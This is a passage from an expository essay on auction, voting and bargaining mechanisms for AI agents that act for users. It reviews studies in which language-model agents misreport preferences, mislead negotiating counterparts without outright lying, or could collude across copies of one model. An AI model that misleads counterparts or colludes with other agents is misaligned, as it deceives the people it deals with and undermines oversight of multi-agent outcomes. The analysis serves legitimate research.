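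A language model may also give different values for differently worded prompts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG therefore fails for such agents, because for any payment scheme some choice of prompts makes a truthful report worse than a false one. This is a serious problem if the preferences belong to the model. But if the morning is worth $60 to A, the wording of the prompt doesn't change that. An agent that reports $45 has misjudged the morning's value to A, and reporting $60 would still have been best. The objection is stronger if A has no settled view and the agent's questions partly create one.

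Sometimes an item's value depends on what other bidders know. Suppose Rowan's agent has only seen photographs of Celine's bike, while its rivals have ridden it. If they all bid low, the bike is probably worse than it looks. Rowan's agent wins mostly when the others know something bad, so it should bid less than the photographs suggest. *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) lists lying in such auctions as a limitation of the second-price rule, along with collusion and dishonest auctioneers.

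VCG stops a single agent from gaining by misreporting, but it doesn't stop a group. If the agents for B and C each claim $200 for the afternoon, neither changes the result on its own, so both pay nothing and save $50 between them. They would have got the afternoon anyway, but if the morning were worth $100 to A, the same misreports would give them the afternoon when the morning was worth more overall. B could do this alone by registering two agents. There is some risk, because if A's agent claimed $300 for the morning, B and C would each have to pay $100. Ephrati and Rosenschein listed coalitions as an unsolved problem in 1991. An agent invited to join a coalition may serve its user best by misreporting.

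The agents also have to trust the operator. Suppose Rowan's agent bids $95 and the best rival bids $70. A dishonest seller who can see the bids could invent another at $94 and make Rowan pay $24 more. An agent that suspects this should bid less than its principal's true value, as it would in an auction where winners pay what they bid. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left, offers some protection. The seller can still plant a false bidder, but doesn't know when Rowan's agent would drop out and could be left with the bike.

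Even an honest operator may be unable to find the best outcome if there are too many combinations to check. If the mechanism uses an approximation instead, a misreport can sometimes get the user a better outcome. *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (2025) proposes fining agents for misreports. Suppose the mechanism guarantees a fraction α of the best possible total, no agent can contribute more than *C*, and the operator detects a misreport with probability ρ. Agents then do best by reporting truthfully if the fine is greater than (1 − α)*C*/ρ. If α is 0.9, *C* is $100 and the operator catches half of all misreports, the fine must be more than $20. This could work for checkable claims, such as how much data a device has sent. It is much harder to see how an operator would detect that the morning is worth $60 to A and not $80.

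Finally, the proof doesn't cover what happens after the mechanism chooses. If Rowan's agent reveals that a bike is worth $95 to Rowan, the next seller might refuse to take less than $90. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026) proves that truthful bidding remains best in repeated second-price auctions if today's bid doesn't affect future prices. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) likewise derives truthful bidding by assuming that agents care only about the immediate transaction. A user who will be back next week usually cares about later transactions too.

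Two auctions that are each strategy-proof may not be strategy-proof when run in sequence. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025) considers advertisers who bid first to influence which question a user sees, then to place an advert beside the answer. Both stages use VCG, which is strategy-proof on its own. In one example, an advertiser gains nothing by bidding its true value but gains 1 by overbidding at 20.

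Agents can protect their users by revealing less, but this may weaken the guarantee that the truth is their best report. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* acknowledges that an early version of the Clarke tax required agents to reveal all their preferences. The 1994 meeting system has a version in which users keep their calendars private and declare only when they are free. Anyone who wants to exclude a time must show a signed receipt for another meeting. Truthful reporting is then best if everyone else is truthful, but no longer best regardless of what the others do.

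### A reason to be truthful, but not a duty

Under a strategy-proof rule, an agent that cares only about its user's interests has no reason to misreport. Ephrati and colleagues present this as an advantage, because agents "tell the truth out of their own self-interest" and nobody has to assume they are benevolent. But an agent with no other reason to be truthful will misreport when it finds a rule under which misreporting benefits its user.

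Self-interest also doesn't rule out misreports that cost the user nothing. In the table, B's claim of 200 leaves B no worse off and saves C $20, so B's agent might make it as a favour to C. If A's agent is sure that the afternoon will win by 70 to 60, it could claim 69 out of spite, to make B and C each pay $9 more. A would lose nothing unless the agent had misjudged the other reports. If these claims are wrong, it must be for a reason other than A's or B's interests, such as that the form asked what a time was worth and the agent knowingly gave a false answer.

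### How language models report under these rules

A strategy-proof rule doesn't help much if the agent fails to notice that truth is its best report. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested this with a sealed-bid auction that used VCG pricing. Three agents had private values for an item, the highest being 90 and the next 65, so the agent with the highest value should have won and paid 65. They ran 30 auctions with each of two Llama models. As the bidder with the highest value, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The bidder with the highest value won every auction with both models.

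The rule was strategy-proof with both models, but one of them didn't consistently use the best strategy. That describes the result more accurately than Albayaydh and Zhao's conclusion that strategy-proofness depends on the model. If the closest rival bid its true value of 65, every bid between 75 and 100 won at the same price, so the smaller model's errors cost its user nothing. Against other rivals, they could have been expensive. A bid of 75 would have lost to a bid of 80, and a bid of 100 could have meant paying 95 for something worth 90. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that someone who checked only whether the right bidder won wouldn't have noticed the difference between the models.

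In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) told each of five models to maximise its expected profit. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B mostly bid below their value, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to bid above it. GPT-5-mini, the only model that reasoned at length before bidding, bid its value. In one of the human experiments that Shah and colleagues use for comparison, about half the bidders bid truthfully and about 40 per cent bid above their value.

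The other models most likely didn't fully work out the rule, since they err in both directions and the reasoning model hardly errs at all. How the auction is presented also matters. People bid closer to their value when the price rises on a clock and they only have to decide whether to stay in, and so did the models for which there was enough data. Just describing a sealed-bid auction as a clock auction improved the bids of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

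*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studied rules that match applicants to places without payments. Some of these rules are strategy-proof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people could rank the overall outcomes in any order, and these applicants care only about their own place. Groups of five agents, controlled by GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, applied for five places as jobseekers, pupils or parents looking for a nursery. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable misreports easier to find.

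Under deferred acceptance, each applicant applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others. Rejected applicants try their next choice, and a school can drop someone it was keeping if a better applicant arrives. Asking for a popular school first therefore doesn't hurt an applicant's chances elsewhere, and ranking schools truthfully is a dominant strategy. In the two markets that allow a direct comparison with people, the models submitted their true ranking 95 per cent of the time, against about 55 per cent for human subjects. Under random serial dictatorship, where applicants choose in a random order, the models were truthful 99 to 100 per cent of the time. Earlier studies found 40 to 60 per cent for people, though they used different instructions.

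The models did less well with top trading cycles, a more complicated rule in which applicants in effect swap the places where they have priority. The rule is strategy-proof, but Gemini's rate of truthful reports was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. Gemini was usually more truthful under a modified form of deferred acceptance that isn't strategy-proof. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may have misunderstood the complicated rules or reasoned too cleverly about them. Averaged across the rules, agents were slightly less truthful when looking for jobs (about 58 per cent of the time) than when looking for schools or nurseries (62 per cent).

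These agents reported rankings, not intensities, so the experiment can't show whether a model would exaggerate how much its user cares.

Hoshino and colleagues also tested the Boston rule, under which schools make their acceptances final in every round. An applicant who asks for a popular school first and is rejected may find their second choice already full, so they can sometimes do better by putting a safer school first. The models often misreported under this rule, and misreporting frequently got them a better place. In their reasoning, they sometimes named a rule or mentioned its dominant strategy, although the prompts did neither. They were therefore probably truthful under deferred acceptance because they calculated that the truth would get them the best place, and users and counterparts shouldn't count on their honesty when a false report would get a better result.

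## Voting and sharing with a limited budget of influence

VCG removes the reward for exaggerating by charging money, but many groups don't want their members to pay for a decision. They can instead give each member a limited budget of influence, so an agent that claims more on one issue has less left for the others. The best-known scheme of this kind is quadratic voting. Its reasoning is easiest to follow in the original version, where *v* votes cost *v* squared dollars.

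### Why the price is squared

Suppose A, B and C choose their meeting time by buying votes. As before, the morning is worth $60 to A, and the afternoon is worth $40 to B and $30 to C. Each agent believes that one more vote raises its side's chance of winning by *p*, say 0.1. If winning is worth *u* to the user, then *v* votes bring an expected benefit of *puv* and cost *v*², so:

expected gain = *puv* − *v*²

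Each extra vote adds *pu* to the benefit and about 2*v* to the cost. The agent should buy votes until these are equal, at *v* = *pu*/2. A's agent therefore buys 3 votes, B's buys 2 and C's buys 1.5. The afternoon wins 3.5 to 3, and the votes are proportional to the dollar values.

If A's agent acted as though the morning were worth $120, it would buy 6 votes for $36. Those votes would raise A's chance of winning by 0.6, which is worth $36 to A, so A would have no expected gain. Understating would also reduce A's expected gain, from $9 with 3 votes to $6.75 with 1.5.

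If every vote has the same price, the option worth less overall can win. Suppose each vote costs $5, and a vote is worth $6 to A, who wants the morning, and $4 to B and $3 to C, who both want the afternoon. A's agent buys as many votes as A can afford and the others buy none, so the morning wins even though the afternoon is worth more overall.

In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove that a quadratic price is the only one under which the side with the larger total value always wins, provided that all voters have the same *p*. If *v* votes cost *v* to the power 1.1, which is close to a constant price, and A's preference is one and a half times as strong as B's, A buys about 58 times as many votes. If the price rises very steeply, everyone buys almost the same number of votes, so the result is close to one person, one vote.

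*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) shows that the assumption that everyone has the same *p* isn't quite right. Suppose most members of a large group favour a proposal. They expect it to pass, so each buys very few votes, and one opponent with an unusually strong preference may find it worth buying enough to overturn the result alone. In Lalley and Weyl's model, the chance that a group contains such an "extremist" is roughly inversely proportional to its size. Nearly everyone else buys votes in proportion to value, so the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

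Even in a large group, truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy, whereas under VCG it is. An agent has to guess *p*, and two agents whose users care equally will buy different numbers of votes if they guess differently.

### What equal credits change

To avoid favouring the rich, Lalley and Weyl's 2018 paper proposes giving each voter "voice credits" to spend over many decisions. Voters can save credits for later, so credits work much like money, and an agent still has to decide how much to spend in total.

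An agent has no reason to save credits that expire after a single ballot. Suppose Rowan's office gives everyone 100 credits to vote on a bike shed and a new kitchen, which are worth 3 and 4 to Rowan on his own scale. If an issue is worth *u* to him and an extra vote has probability *p* of deciding it, that vote brings an expected *pu*. The vote costs about 2*v* credits when the agent has already cast *v* votes on the issue, so each credit brings about *pu*/(2*v*). Rowan's agent should move credits to the issue where a credit brings more, until credits bring the same on both. Its votes on each issue are then proportional to *pu*.

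If one more vote is equally likely to change either result, the agent casts 6 votes for the shed and 8 for the kitchen, using 36 + 64 = 100 credits. With equal credits, the votes reflect only how Rowan's own concerns compare with each other. Rowan's agent therefore can't gain influence by exaggerating both concerns equally, because multiplying both values by ten leaves the votes unchanged.

The agent can still distort the comparison between the two issues, even without meaning to deceive. If a vote on the kitchen is only half as likely to change the result as one on the shed, the agent should reduce the kitchen's weight from 4 to 2, keep the shed's at 3, and cast about 8.3 votes for the shed and 5.5 for the kitchen. Rowan's expected benefit is about 6 per cent higher than with 6 and 8 votes, but anyone who takes the votes as a measure of intensity will conclude that he cares more about the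 shed. If the agent is certain that the kitchen will be approved anyway, it should put all 10 votes on the shed, and Rowan will appear not to care about the kitchen.

Whether this is a false statement depends on the ballot's instructions. If they let voters spend their credits as they like, 8.3 and 5.5 are not claims about value, any more than a low bid is in an auction where winners pay what they bid. If they ask voters to show how much each issue matters to them, Rowan's agent has answered falsely. An office that wants to know what people care about should perhaps ask that separately, and not use the answers to decide anything.

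### Quotas for strong claims

A budget can also limit how often an agent may claim that something matters a lot, without putting a price on each claim. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) set out the theory in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, which *Econometrica* published in 2007.

In a version of their main example, two agents choose between morning and afternoon for a meeting. Each user is equally likely to prefer either time, and equally likely to care a little (1) or a lot (2). The organiser adds up the claims for each time and tosses a coin if they tie. If the other agent is truthful, a claim of 1 gets the user's preferred time with probability 5/8, and a claim of 2 gets it with probability 7/8. An agent whose user cares only a little will therefore claim 2. Once both agents always claim 2, the organiser can tell which time each user prefers, but not how much they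 care.

Now suppose the agents have many meetings to arrange, and each must claim 2 for exactly half of them. Consider one meeting that matters a lot to the user and one that matters a little. If the agent reports both truthfully, the user's expected benefit is 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375. If it swaps the claims, the expected benefit falls to 2 × 5/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 2.125, because the agent can overstate one meeting only by understating the other.

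Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that quotas on agents' claims work for a wide class of decisions. The organiser starts with a rule for choosing outcomes that no other rule could improve on for everyone, judged before people know their preferences. Each agent's claims must then match the expected frequencies of its user's preferences. As the number of decisions grows, the results approach those the rule would give if everyone were truthful. An agent that is as truthful as its quota allows also gets close to the intended average benefit for its user, whatever the other agents do. This guarantee is weaker than making truthfulness a dominant strategy, but it means that a truthful agent doesn't have to trust the others.

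An office could apply this to AI agents that book meetings. If about a quarter of each user's meetings are urgent, an agent booking 20 meetings a month would have to mark exactly five as urgent. If seven are urgent one month, it must mark two of them as ordinary, and if only three are, it must mark two ordinary ones as urgent. If urgent meetings arise independently, the true number typically differs from the quota by about 2, or 10 per cent of all meetings. Over 2,000 meetings, the typical difference is about 19, or 1 per cent. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the original bound on how many false claims agents make under such quotas, but the share of claims that are false still shrinks towards zero as the number of meetings grows.

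Better wording on the form would avoid most of these false claims. If it asks for "the five meetings that matter most this month", the agent can answer truthfully no matter how many meetings are urgent.

Another weakness of quotas is that an agent can gain by predicting what the others will claim. Suppose Rowan's agent knows that everyone else wants the same time as Rowan for his most important meeting. It will get that time anyway, so it can use the "urgent" label on something trivial. The kitchen vote had the same problem. Jackson and Sonnenschein's argument depends on agents' expectations not differing much from one decision to another.

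The organiser also has to know how often each user's meetings are really urgent. A quarter of meetings may be right for a press officer but far too many for an archivist. The theory also assumes that preferences are independent from one decision to the next, whereas urgent meetings tend to cluster. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies someone who delegates several decisions to a better-informed agent and wants the best guarantee without knowing how the circumstances of those decisions are related. In that case, linking the decisions brings no benefit.

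### Extra accounts and allied agents

Quadratic voting assumes that each person has one account. Casting 10 votes on an issue costs 100 credits from one account, but only 50 if the votes are split evenly between two accounts. If the organiser gives every account its own 100 credits, a second account is worth even more, because its owner can cast 20 votes on one issue instead of 10. Someone who votes from two accounts is falsely claiming to be two people, and the conventions of haggling don't excuse that.

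*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in organisations that run on a blockchain, where members vote with tokens and anyone can open new accounts. Someone who divides their tokens equally among *n* accounts gets √*n* times as many votes as they would with one account. Fees reduce the advantage but don't remove it. Suppose a voter has 100 tokens and each account costs one token to set up and use. The best plan is to open 50 accounts with one token left in each, which gives 50 votes instead of 10. With 200 tokens the voter could cast 100 votes, so influence is again proportional to wealth, which quadratic voting was meant to prevent.

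Bennett and colleagues recalculated the ten most recent votes in each of five such organisations as if they had used quadratic voting. Splitting accounts would have multiplied an attacker's votes by a factor of 1,172 to 4,039. In Uniswap, one of the five, an attacker could have spent roughly $75,000 to win a vote with about $300 million at stake. These are worst cases for systems that don't check identity. An employer that issues one ballot per employee is much safer, though its agents may still cooperate.

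Suppose Rowan cares only about the shed and Celine only about the kitchen. If their agents act separately, each casts 10 votes on its own user's issue. If the agents make a deal, each can spend 50 credits on the shed and 50 on the kitchen, which buys about 7.1 votes on each. Both issues then get about 14.1 votes, so Rowan and Celine both gain, but each agent has misreported its user's preferences by voting as if the user cared equally about the two issues.

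Each agent has a reason to break the deal. Rowan, for example, does best if Celine's agent helps with the shed while his own agent spends nothing on the kitchen. Such deals are hard to enforce between people when the ballot is secret. They may be easier between copies of one model, since an agent that keeps its word has some reason to expect a copy with similar instructions to do the same. Copies could also vote alike without any deal. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) finds that interaction between language models can strengthen their individual biases, create new ones or overturn their preferences, and that these effects change with group size in unexpected ways. Testing one agent may therefore reveal little about how a thousand copies would vote.

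Coordination has already caused trouble in quadratic funding, a related scheme used by the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin. The scheme adds up the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the total. One donation of $100 gives $100, but a hundred donations of $1 give $10,000, which the platform scales down to fit the money available. For *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight people who managed funding rounds at Gitcoin, and six complained that the rule favoured the most popular projects. Supporters of a project could draw money away from other projects by donating together. The paper introduces a correction that accounts for connections between donors, and Gitcoin has used it in 89 per cent of its rounds since.

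The correction can be extended to quadratic voting. An organiser might treat two agents as connected if they run on the same model, but users would then lose influence merely for choosing a popular product.

Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas resist coalitions better, at least in theory. The most any coalition member can gain per decision shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

Differences in information can also distort the vote when nobody cooperates. Suppose a colleague shares Rowan's preferences exactly, but only Rowan's agent has found out that the kitchen is certain to be approved. Rowan's agent casts 10 votes for the shed, while the colleague's agent casts 6. Rowan now has more influence over the only issue still open, although both care about it equally. Users with better agents would probably have this advantage regularly.

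### How people spend their votes

Experiments suggest that people mostly cast more votes on issues they care more about, but don't follow the theory closely. Lalley and Weyl (2018) cite laboratory studies of quadratic voting in which votes were roughly proportional to how much voters valued the outcome. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested a scheme that lets voters save votes for later decisions. Their subjects also cast more votes when they cared more, and the group's total benefit was close to the theoretical prediction even though the subjects didn't use the best strategies.

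*Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) tested two voting systems on real political questions. In 2016 the researchers recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four proposals for the state ballot, on bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Participants first said how they would vote, then divided 100 points among the proposals by importance. About half then received one bonus vote to use on any proposal. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5 or one with a weight of 2. To give the choices some consequence, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting each proposal that passed.

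Of those with a bonus vote, 74 per cent used it on the proposal to which they had given the most points. Under quadratic voting, 40 per cent chose the single heaviest vote, though in theory only 24 per cent should have, given the points they had assigned. These voters overstated how much their main concern mattered compared with the rest. Casella and Sanchez describe this as a bias towards fewer, heavier votes, and it may not have been an attempt to gain an advantage.

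Both schemes gave the same four results as majority voting, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group. They judged the results by the points voters had assigned. Based on people's actual choices, quadratic voting achieved 64 per cent of the possible improvement over majority voting, and the bonus vote 29 per cent. However, the differences in average benefit were not statistically significant. Quadratic voting also made things worse overall in 36 per cent of the simulations in which it let a minority win.

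The points were unverified reports of intensity. Casella and Sanchez considered rewarding participants in proportion to the points they gave to proposals their side won, but this would have encouraged participants to put their points on the least contested proposals. The researchers instead paid nothing for this part and relied on the fixed budget to encourage truthful answers.

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) checked reported intensity against behaviour. They randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to one of three surveys about ten policies. One asked how strongly people favoured or opposed each policy, another also asked how important it was to them personally, and the last gave them 100 credits for quadratic voting. Participants could then act on their opinions, for example by donating to a gun-control group or writing to a senator about the minimum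 wage. Adding the question about importance helped identify who would act, but quadratic voting gave the most consistent improvement. Loyal party supporters can call every party policy "extremely important" in an ordinary survey, but limited credits force them to choose which policies to emphasise.

This is good evidence that a budget can reveal intensity when the votes don't decide anything. It doesn't show that people would vote the same way in a binding election, where they would have a reason to save credits for close contests. More informative surveys also may not change decisions. In a Brisbane pilot, Bassetti, Chen and Dias gave city councillors survey results in either the quadratic or the ordinary format (*Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*). They detected no difference in how closely the councillors' votes followed residents'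 preferences, though the study was small.

### Language models with votes to spend

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language-model agents report their users' preference intensity truthfully under quadratic voting. *Break my instrument before I run it*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulation in which language models vote this way. Its author asks what predicts whether an agent will spend nine credits on one issue, and reports finding no published way to measure such "conviction".

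Some research comes close. *MALLM* (2025) is a framework for groups of language models that solve problems together, and in one of its voting methods each agent divides 10 points among the proposed solutions. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) includes the same method in its experiments. But each additional point given to a solution uses the same amount of the budget, and the agents are judging answers to a task rather than representing users who want different things.

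*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test of misreporting. A model receives its true preferences, the other voters' ballots and the voting rule. A program then tries every ballot the model could have cast to see whether a false one would have got a better result. The design includes 600 elections under five voting rules, with prompts that encourage either sincere or strategic voting. The paper doesn't report how any language model performed, and none of the five rules has a budget for expressing intensity.

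Other studies examine how well models vote on people's behalf. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 vote on options from an earlier experiment with human voters, and found that the voting method and the order of the options affected the outcome. *Generative AI voting* (2026) looks at models that represent people who abstain, and concludes that fair voting methods can withstand the models' biases and inconsistencies.

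*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) suggests that investment funds could use language models to vote for their investors. The model would estimate the probability that each investor supports a proposal, and the fund could add up these probabilities, weighted by how much each person has invested. The probability could easily be mistaken for a measure of intensity. A figure of 0.9 means the model is fairly sure the investor would vote yes, but the investor may hardly care.

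Researchers could run a basic test of quadratic voting with little more than Rowan's ballot. They could tell an agent that the shed and the kitchen are worth 3 and 4 to its user, and that a vote on the kitchen is half as likely to change the result as a vote on the shed. An agent that maximises its user's expected benefit would cast about 8.3 votes on the shed and 5.5 on the kitchen. The researchers could then change the instructions to ask how much each issue matters, and see whether the agent switches to 6 and 8.

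## Haggling over one price

When a buyer and a seller haggle over a single item, no fixed budget of points limits their claims, and there is usually no outsider willing to put in the money that VCG would need. Each extra dollar on the price goes from the buyer to the seller, so the buyer's agent has a reason to understate what the item is worth to its user, and the seller's agent has a reason to overstate the lowest price its user would accept. If both agents exaggerate too much, they lose a deal that both users wanted.

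### The sealed-offer game

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses this trade-off with a simple game. The buyer and the seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade, and they can't try again.

Suppose the item is worth *v* to the buyer and *c* to the seller, both in hundreds of dollars. Each side knows its own figure, and knows only that the other's is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the best-known equilibrium of this game, the two sides follow these rules:

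buyer's bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12

seller's ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

It is an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its own rule alone. The buyer's rule comes from weighing two effects. Under the seller's rule, asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises a bid of *b* slightly, it picks up deals with sellers who ask just over *b*, and each of these is worth *v* − *b* to it. But it also pays more, by half of the increase, in every deal it would have made anyway, which means every deal with a seller who asks between 1/4 and *b*. The two effects balance when:

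*v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2

Solving for *b* gives the buyer's rule, and the same reasoning from the other side gives the seller's.

If Rowan values Celine's bike at $95 and Celine would accept as little as $50, Rowan's agent bids about $72 and Celine's asks about $58. They trade at $65, which happens to be the price their agents settled on in Anthropic's trial. Both agents shade their offers heavily, but the two values are far enough apart that the bid still exceeds the ask.

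Under these rules the bid reaches the ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, so every deal worth less than $25 fails. These are 44 per cent of all the deals worth making, but they are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still realise 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of the possible gain.

A buyer with *v* = 0.8 values the bike at $80, and a seller with *c* = 0.6 values it at $60. The table shows what happens if each either follows the equilibrium rule or states the true figure.

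| Buyer's bid | Seller's ask | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded, $61.67 | Shaded, $65 | No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Shaded, $61.67 | True, $60 | $60.83 | $19.17 | $0.83 |
| True, $80 | Shaded, $65 | $72.50 | $7.50 | $12.50 |
| True, $80 | True, $60 | $70 | $10 | $10 |

When both sides shade, they miss a deal worth $20. If only the seller is truthful, the price is about 0.61 and the buyer takes nearly all the surplus. The seller still gains 83 cents, and it would have gained nothing by shading.

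The seller doesn't know which buyer it has met, though, so it can't tailor its ask to this one. Against a buyer who values the bike at $100 and bids $75, asking $65 brings a price of $70, while asking its true value of $60 brings only $67.50. Across all the buyers it might meet, this seller expects to gain an average of about $1.13 by shading and $0.84 by telling the truth. Telling the truth therefore reduces its expected gain by about a quarter, and the proportion is about the same for buyers and for sellers with other values.

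The honest ask also makes a deal one and a half times as likely and raises the buyer's expected gain from $3.75 to about $5.63. On average, then, honesty costs the seller 28 cents and brings the buyer $1.88. An agent that serves only its own user has no reason to make that trade, but anyone affected by how both sides' agents behave might well want it to.

### What no bargaining rule can do

It is natural to ask whether a cleverer rule would make honesty free. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that there is a limit to what any rule can do. Their theorem assumes that each side knows its own value, and that the two values are independent of each other. Each value can fall anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. Both sides are also risk-neutral and value every dollar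 equally. Under these conditions, no rule can have all four of the following properties:

- Each side does best by reporting its true value, provided that the other does too.
- Nobody who knows their own value expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.
- The item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The theorem covers free-form haggling as well as formal mechanisms. A mediator could ask both sides for their true values and then play the haggling game for them, making the offers that each would have made. If an agent could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing the original game differently, but in equilibrium it was already playing its best strategy. So some truthful mechanism can achieve any outcome that haggling can achieve in equilibrium, a result economists call the revelation principle. Since no truthful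 mechanism can have all three of the other properties, no style of haggling can either.

When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that under any rule with the first three properties, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average in the deals that go through. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average difference would be only 1/3, so no such rule can achieve this. An outsider could make it possible by putting in money, but would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average each time a buyer and a seller met. On the bike's scale that is $16.67, the same as the average gain from trade per meeting if every worthwhile deal went through.

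They also show that, for these values, no voluntary rule produces a larger total gain than the sealed-offer equilibrium, so private information makes the 16 per cent loss unavoidable.

The theorem still allows negotiators to report truthfully if the mediator uses a different rule. Under one such rule, the two sides trade if the buyer's reported value is at least $25 above the seller's, and the price is one third of the sum of the two reports and $50. Rowan's agent reports $95, Celine's reports $50, and the price is a third of $195, or $65 again. Each agent now does best by telling the truth if the other does, because the rule already includes the shading they would otherwise do themselves. An agent that refuses to misstate its user's value therefore loses nothing here, as long as both sides accept such a mediator.

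The mediator has to stick to the rule even when it blocks a worthwhile deal. If the reports are $80 and $60, the mediator must refuse the deal even though the reports imply a gain of $20. Once agents learn that it makes exceptions in such cases, they have a reason to shade their reports again. Lecture notes from Ohio State University list this commitment among the assumptions behind the revelation principle. A program whose code both sides can inspect might make the commitment more convincingly than a human mediator.

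Every worthwhile trade can also happen in several cases that the theorem doesn't cover. If everyone knows that any seller would accept $60 and any buyer would pay it, a fixed price of $60 always works and nobody has to report anything. A fixed price can also work if only a few values are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade.

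Ownership also affects the incentive to misreport. Suppose two flatmates each own half of a sofa and one will buy the other out. The Ohio State University notes describe a rule under which the flatmate who reports the higher value takes the sofa and pays the other a third of that value. A seller is tempted to overstate the value and a buyer to understate it, but neither flatmate knows in advance which they will be, so the two temptations cancel out. Honest reports always give the sofa to the flatmate who values it more.

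Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that the result depends on assuming people value every dollar equally. If the two sides are sufficiently risk-averse, or if their wealth affects their choices enough, efficient trade is possible after all.

### Five models haggling over groceries

The equilibrium describes agents that calculate perfectly and exchange no messages, but language models make errors and can talk. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gave them a longer version of the sealed-offer game, in which buyer and seller each submitted an offer and a written message in every round, for up to six rounds. The items were ten cheap goods such as rice, salt and bananas. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00.

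Because those ranges don't overlap, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to this experiment. A price of $2.10 would have suited both sides every time, and the agents reached a deal in at least 97.5 per cent of trials. The experiment tests how they divided the gain and what they said while negotiating.

The same model played both sides in each trial. There were five models, with 80 trials for each of four conditions. In one condition both sides knew both limits, and in another neither side knew the other's. In the remaining two, one side knew both limits while the other knew only the range. GPT-5.2 then read the conversations, given the true limits, and rated how honest the informed agent had been about its own limit on a scale from 0 to 4. An outright lie scores 0, and a misleading but technically true claim scores 1. An agent that keeps quiet about whatever would hurt its side,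 for example by declining to name its limit, scores 2. Higher scores are for volunteering more.

| Model | Informed seller: honesty | Informed seller: share of gain | Informed buyer: honesty | Informed buyer: share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 29% | 1.02 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 28% | 1.01 | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 33% | 1.16 | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 41% | 1.26 | 33% |
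| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 42% | 1.23 | 35% |

An average close to 1 suggests that the typical informed agent misled its counterpart without quite lying. Yet in every case the informed side got the worse price. Bargaining theory usually predicts the opposite, since an agent that knows the other side's limit should be able to push the price most of the way to it.

The offers explain most of the reversal. An uninformed agent tended to open near the favourable end of its given range. About two thirds of these opening offers were beyond the counterpart's true limit, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when both sides had full information. The uninformed agent then conceded a lot but still finished ahead. Informed agents made less extreme opening offers and conceded more, perhaps because their information showed that a deal was available.

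Miceli-Barone and colleagues also reran the trials with GPT-5.2 and no messages. The uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half and the uninformed seller's hardly changed, so both still came out ahead. The price result therefore came mainly from the agents' offers. The honesty scores, which measure what the agents said, seem to have had surprisingly little to do with the prices.

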